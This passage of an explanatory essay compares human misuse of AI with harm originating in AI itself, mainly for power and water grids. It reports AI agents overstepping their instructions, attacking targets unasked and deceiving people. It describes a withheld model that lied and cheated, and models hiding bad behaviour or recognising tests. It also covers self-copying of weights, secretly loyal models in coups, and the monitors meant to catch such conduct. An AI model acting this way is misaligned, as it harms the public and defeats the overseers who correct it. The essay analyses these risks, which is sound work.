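| Israeli cities, November | Unconfirmed blackout | Nothing public | That there was a cyberattack |

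The attackers may have used AI even where the third column has gaps, because a person who asks a language model to explain a manual may leave no trace at the victim's site. Investigators know so much about Monterrey because Gambit recovered material that most attackers keep to themselves. The attackers in July could have used AI without anyone outside their team being able to tell.

### Plans for attacks

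*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes an October study in which Frenos, a security company, tried to measure what AI could contribute to such attacks. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 in which a model had to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The researchers gave the models information about possible targets and an objective.

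| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so luck can't explain the gap between 90% and 30%. The cause is unclear. Three models that Frenos placed at the frontier failed more than two-thirds of the time and did worse than a model anyone can download. Their safeguards may have made them refuse, in which case their low scores are weak evidence of their ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

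Frenos gave the models information about the target that a real attacker would have to gather, and no model had to carry out its plan against equipment that might behave unexpectedly or staff who might notice. AISI's tests on cyber ranges are better evidence of whether models can carry out an attack, because the models have to attempt one, though only on a simulated network.

Frenos also sells security products, and alarming results are good for its business, so the study would be more convincing if someone else repeated it with named models. The scores might also be too low. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had guided the models with a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have improved their scores.

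Even a 36% success rate may seem high to an attacker who can keep trying, because the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 74%. But the attacker also has to recognise which plan works. An experienced engineer might manage that, but a beginner, whom AI is supposed to help most, would have trouble telling a good plan from a bad one.

### Has anyone taken over a grid's AI?

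An attacker could also turn a utility's own AI against it, though there is no public case of anyone taking over an AI that operates a power grid.

The nearest parallel is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's own investigation found that the hackers spent months on preparation, which included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools, according to a November 2026 article in Futurism. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool to hijack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

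If that account is right, at least one group of attackers has found a company's own AI worth taking over. But a cryptocurrency theft is poor evidence that anyone could black out a city in the same way. An exchange may never recover what was stolen, while a utility can disconnect a hijacked AI and return to manual control if its staff still know how.

The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring. Most AI on power grids still just gives advice, so attackers have had very few systems worth taking over. Utilities may have AI assistants in their offices long before they let AI control switches, and an attacker might start with those assistants.

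### Less skill, but how much more damage?

Security experts mostly think AI is making familiar attacks easier, not creating new kinds. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to get hold of an industrial device, or work through its technical manuals, before they could attack it successfully. AI can shorten that preparation. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma Security similarly says AI makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit.

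The Monterrey case and the August advisory fit this view well, but the July attacks fit it less well. Somebody reached more than 100 water systems, apparently by picking the easiest targets, and there is no public evidence that they needed AI. Lack of skill was probably never the main obstacle to attacking equipment this badly protected. A state with its own specialists can also manage without AI, although AI would save them time. I expect AI to make the most difference for attackers who have a motive but no specialists, when the equipment they target is too unusual for them to understand without help.

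Fewer obstacles would probably mean more attacks, which matters even if each attack does no more damage than before. To use invented numbers, if one attack in 500 causes serious harm, 100 attacks a year would cause it about once every five years, and 1,000 would cause it about twice a year. A run of minor incidents is therefore only partly reassuring.

Less skilled attackers may also do damage by accident. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack could disrupt an essential service. A beginner who runs AI-written code on machinery that is new to both of them might cause a shutdown while only trying to explore the system.

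Braham recovered in a couple of hours because its workers had only one pump to deal with and could reach it. If this happened to every town in a county at once, they might have to wait for the same few contractors. Simultaneous failures are even more dangerous on a power grid. Thomas points out that AI doesn't need to eat or sleep, and software that studies hundreds of sites simultaneously could be more useful to an attacker than slightly cleverer software that studies one.

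The damage so far has been small, but some attackers may be choosing not to do worse. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China, which has hidden inside American infrastructure without causing a major disruption. They believe it is keeping its access for a conflict, such as an invasion of Taiwan. The agencies behind the August advisory suspect something similar of the people using AI-written code. If the agencies are right, the harm done by December 2026 reflects those attackers' current aims more than the limits of their abilities.

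On balance, there is good support for the claim that AI reduces the skill and time attackers need, but not for the stronger claim that it is already making attacks on power and water systems more destructive. Ukraine's 2015 blackout cut off far more people than any confirmed attack using AI has.

If AI mainly helps people exploit old weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses will protect against attackers with and without AI. But the fixes cost money. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, many of which have only one or two operators and decades-old equipment. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but it withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

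Volunteers from the hacking conference DEF CON have been advising rural utilities, and a project with Vanderbilt University is training AI agents to defend water systems against attackers in real time. Lee thinks the country also needs political leaders willing to ask people to pay a little more for water and electricity, but he doubts another attack will be enough to produce such leaders.

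## How do the two risks differ, and where do they meet?

One difference between misuse and AI-originated risk is how people can respond. Whoever stopped the water pump in Braham had a reason, and the police could in principle arrest them. If a flaw in an AI had stopped the pump, there would be nobody to arrest, but engineers could look for the flaw and warn other towns that use the same software.

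| | Misuse | AI-originated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | A person, group or state | No person |
| Can threats and punishment deter it? | Often, if the attackers expect someone to catch them | They can deter careless companies, but probably not the AI |
| What limits the scale? | The attackers' numbers, money, skill and aims | What the AI can reach, and how soon people stop it |
| Does one flaw appear in every copy? | Attackers differ, though copies of a model share weak safeguards | Usually, because copies share their training |
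| What warning should people expect? | Smaller attacks and intelligence reports | Bad behaviour in tests and minor incidents, unless the AI hides it |
| Can people recover? | Usually | Usually from a mistake, but not from a takeover |
| What evidence counts? | Mainly records of past attacks | Mainly experiments, incidents and theory |

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose, but less well on states. The United States charged six Russian officers in 2020 over attacks that included the Ukrainian blackouts, but five years later investigators blamed Russia for the attack on Polish energy sites.

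The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI. People can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but that gives a system like Russell's coffee machine a reason to disable its off switch. Penalties during training work by changing what the AI does rather than by frightening it, though they may also teach it to hide bad behaviour. The law can still deter the company that built the AI.

Copying an AI can make accidents much larger without raising the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 substations each have a human operator with a one-in-1,000 chance of making a disastrous mistake in a given year. About one substation a year will fail, which the grid can survive. Now suppose copies of one AI run all 1,000, with a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a flaw in their shared training causes the same mistake everywhere. The average is still one failure a year, but in most years none fail, and about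 once in 1,000 years they all fail together. Real copies are less uniform than this, as the few refusals in the Hugging Face attack showed.

The rows on warning and recovery have exceptions. Volt Typhoon's hackers have stayed quiet inside American infrastructure for years, so a serious human attack might come without smaller ones first. AI systems showed plenty of warning signs in the summer of 2026, but they may show fewer as they get better at recognising tests. Some misuse would also do permanent harm. Engineers can restore power after a cyberattack, but nobody could reverse the deaths if a terrorist used AI to make and release a virus.

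### Estimating a risk that has no past cases

People have attacked computers for decades, so governments and insurers can count the attacks. If a country averages 100 independent attacks a year and conditions stay the same, it can expect roughly 80 to 120 next year. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI takeover, because no AI has ever taken over.

Ten years without a takeover are weak evidence that the risk is low, because no AI in that time was capable of taking over. Even if each year had been a fair test, the record wouldn't rule out a risk as high as 26% a year, which would still produce ten safe years about one time in twenty.

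The record of misuse gives firm estimates for ordinary attacks but is less helpful for the worst cases. Most of it comes from before AI could write useful code, so the old rate of attacks may not last. Nobody has used AI to black out a whole country, so the chance of that is also partly a matter of judgement.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as uneven. It finds robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence on risks from future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It covers work published before December 2025, so it leaves out the incidents of the following summer. After its own incident, AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. There have been far too few incidents to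 estimate how often they happen, but researchers no longer have to rely entirely on laboratory studies.

### Different remedies

A company can reduce misuse by limiting access to its AI's most dangerous abilities, filtering requests, closing accounts and reporting criminals to the police. These measures can work even if the model's goals are bad. To reduce the risk that comes from the AI itself, a company has to train the model to behave well, test it before anyone relies on it, and sometimes develop new models more slowly to allow time for both.

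OpenAI used both kinds of remedy for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says that malicious people could use the model for severe cyberattacks, or that the model could cause harm by taking unauthorised actions of its own. To prevent misuse, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities at first, and it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also needs its other filters and its monitoring of suspicious accounts.

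To reduce the risk from the model itself, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and put stricter controls on its training systems. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops any that seem unauthorised. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. That review is a sensible check on a model that has gone wrong if the user is honest, but it's useless if the user is the criminal.

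It is hard to tell how well such remedies have worked, because a model that behaves well in its developer's tests may behave badly in someone else's. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra took unsanctioned action more often than Sol.

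### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI rates its models' capabilities separately from their behavior. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

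The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed because of its behaviour, and OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help. That ability may be related to its overstepping, since a model that seldom stops to ask may fail to ask when it should.

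In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical for cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company also rated both High for biological and chemical abilities, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement. So OpenAI has released at least three models with its highest cyber rating, but withheld one that behaved badly in tests. This policy is defensible because filters and access limits can keep a dangerous ability away from most criminals but can't make a deceptive model trustworthy.

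The cyber rating matters for both risks, though, because a model that can break into a well-protected system for a criminal could also do it without being asked.

Withholding a model works better against misuse than against misalignment. Customers can't misuse a model they can't reach, but an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore covers the whole life of a model, from closed test environments during research, to close monitoring inside the company, to misuse and misalignment once outsiders use the model.

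A remedy for one risk can also worsen the other. An AI that obeys every order is easy for its developers to correct, but it will obey criminals too. Training it to refuse bad orders makes it harder to misuse, but it might then mistake a correction for a bad order. Developers can avoid the worst of this conflict by training a model to refuse to help with crimes while still letting people switch it off.

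### What helps against both

A worker who can run a pump by hand can do so after either a cyberattack or an AI failure. Basic security also works against both. After its July incident, AISI said that the most effective response was still standard cyber hygiene, which is also the usual advice for defending against human hackers. One member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, a sensible precaution whether a person or an AI had written it.

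Companies also need to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could use stolen weights without the company's filters, and a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights somewhere its developers couldn't reach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers both theft by an outsider and transfer by the model itself in one definition.

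Manual skills may also protect some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues worry people will lose once AI does all the work. If a grid still needs skilled staff, they have some power to object. But hardened grids and manual controls would be little help against an AI that already controlled the government or company giving the staff their orders.

### Cases that fit neither box

Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to copy a power company's customer records, and the agent causes a blackout while trying to get them. The theft is misuse, but the blackout is AI-originated, because the thief didn't want it. A court might reasonably blame the thief for both. A filter that blocked the request would have prevented both, so safeguards against misuse can also reduce AI-originated harm.

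AISI's incident involved both risks. AISI was testing, in part, whether people could misuse the models for cyberattacks, and during the test the agents targeted strangers without being asked to.

If an AI does damage that a careless operator neither intended nor expected, the harm is AI-originated, though the remedy may still be to change what the operator does. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the system is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A utility can't make its grid less critical, but it can restrict an AI's reach and permissions, as Swissgrid does with its Optimizer.

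A misaligned AI could also work through people. It might pay a contractor to install equipment, or give a minister false advice. Lee argued that an AI would need human helpers to take over, and the police can investigate and deter those helpers even if they can't deter the AI. Law enforcement is therefore some protection against a takeover too. It would be less useful if the helpers didn't know whom they were working for.

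### AI-enabled coups

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

They describe three ways this could help a small group, or even one person. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that was loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty and have them pass it on to their successors, until an army adopted one of these models. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. The plotters might not need a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from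 intervening.

All of this depends on how much work armies and governments give to AI. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could speed up their adoption. The evidence for secret loyalties is limited to experiments in which researchers trained models to hide a goal until the models could act on it. There is no public case of a secretly loyal AI in an army.

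A coup of this kind would be misuse, because people would intend it. It could last much longer than an ordinary dictatorship, since a ruler with AI workers and soldiers would have little to fear from strikes or mutinies. It could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters could hardly ask ordinary staff to monitor the AI, because most staff would oppose the plot. The plotters would therefore have removed many of the people who might have stopped the AI if it had goals of its own.

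Checking a model for hidden goals would help against both dangers, whether the goals came from faulty training or from a disloyal executive. Limiting access to a powerful model keeps it away from criminals, but also concentrates control of it among a few company leaders and officials, the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. A company that restricts a model to a small group therefore needs outsiders who can see what that group does with it.

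### How official documents classify the risks

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The division isn't strict, because in their chapter on loss of control they also consider people who deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think AI should have fewer restrictions. They describe misalignment as the more common concern.

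The EU code calls both risks systemic, but Bengio and colleagues use that word for the effects of widespread AI use, such as changes in the job market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four risks that the code tells developers always to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The European Commission's code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its cyber offence category covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Coups are not among the four main risks it lists, but it includes concentration of power among the wider risks that developers should consider.

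The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Its testing rules address both risks. Testers should try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to get harmful help from a model, and should reduce the chance that the model deceives them about its abilities.

AI companies make a similar distinction. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates the misuse of AI to attack critical infrastructure from threats that arise when a model acts autonomously.

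### If people are dangerous, is AI safe?

ThePrint's *AI isn’t what we should be worried about*, a 2025 essay first published by The Conversation, criticises corporate greed, surveillance and the unauthorised use of books to train AI. It suggests that dread of AI distracts from "humanity's own dark nature". These complaints about people may all be fair, but they don't show that AI is safe, since both people and AI can cause harm.

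Bad human motives could also make harm that originates with the AI itself more likely. A company greedy enough to misuse AI may also release it before it is safe.

The essay's example of a harmless AI is Wintermute, from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, which wants only its freedom. But the essay mentions that Wintermute directs deadly raids to get the tools it needs to escape. An AI that doesn't want to rule anyone, but causes the deaths of people who are in its way, is quite close to what Omohundro and Bostrom feared.

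AI can do harm that nobody wanted, so stopping people who intend harm is not enough. Nobody at AISI wanted an agent to deceive a software maintainer, and nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Carelessness contributed to both incidents, so better rules for people would have helped, but arresting criminals would not have.

### Does talk of takeover distract from present harms?

Even if a takeover is possible, talking about it might distract from the harm AI does now. An essay in The Wire Science suggests that it costs much less for AI companies to warn about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause.

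Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

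This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that readers who worry about takeover will stop worrying about anything else. But the experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read headlines. Parliaments have limited time and charities have limited money, so concern about takeover could still crowd out other problems in both. The experiments also didn't ask people to choose between worrying about takeover and worrying about attacks on power grids.

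Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public action. They find that people become more concerned when messages are about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to relationships and mental health. If that is right, people who warn about takeover may have more trouble getting public attention than they cause for people who warn about other risks.

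How much the two causes compete also depends on which resources they need. A researcher who studies hidden goals in AI models can't spend the same hours catching hackers. But a utility that pays once to train its staff to run substations by hand is preparing for both hackers and faulty AI.
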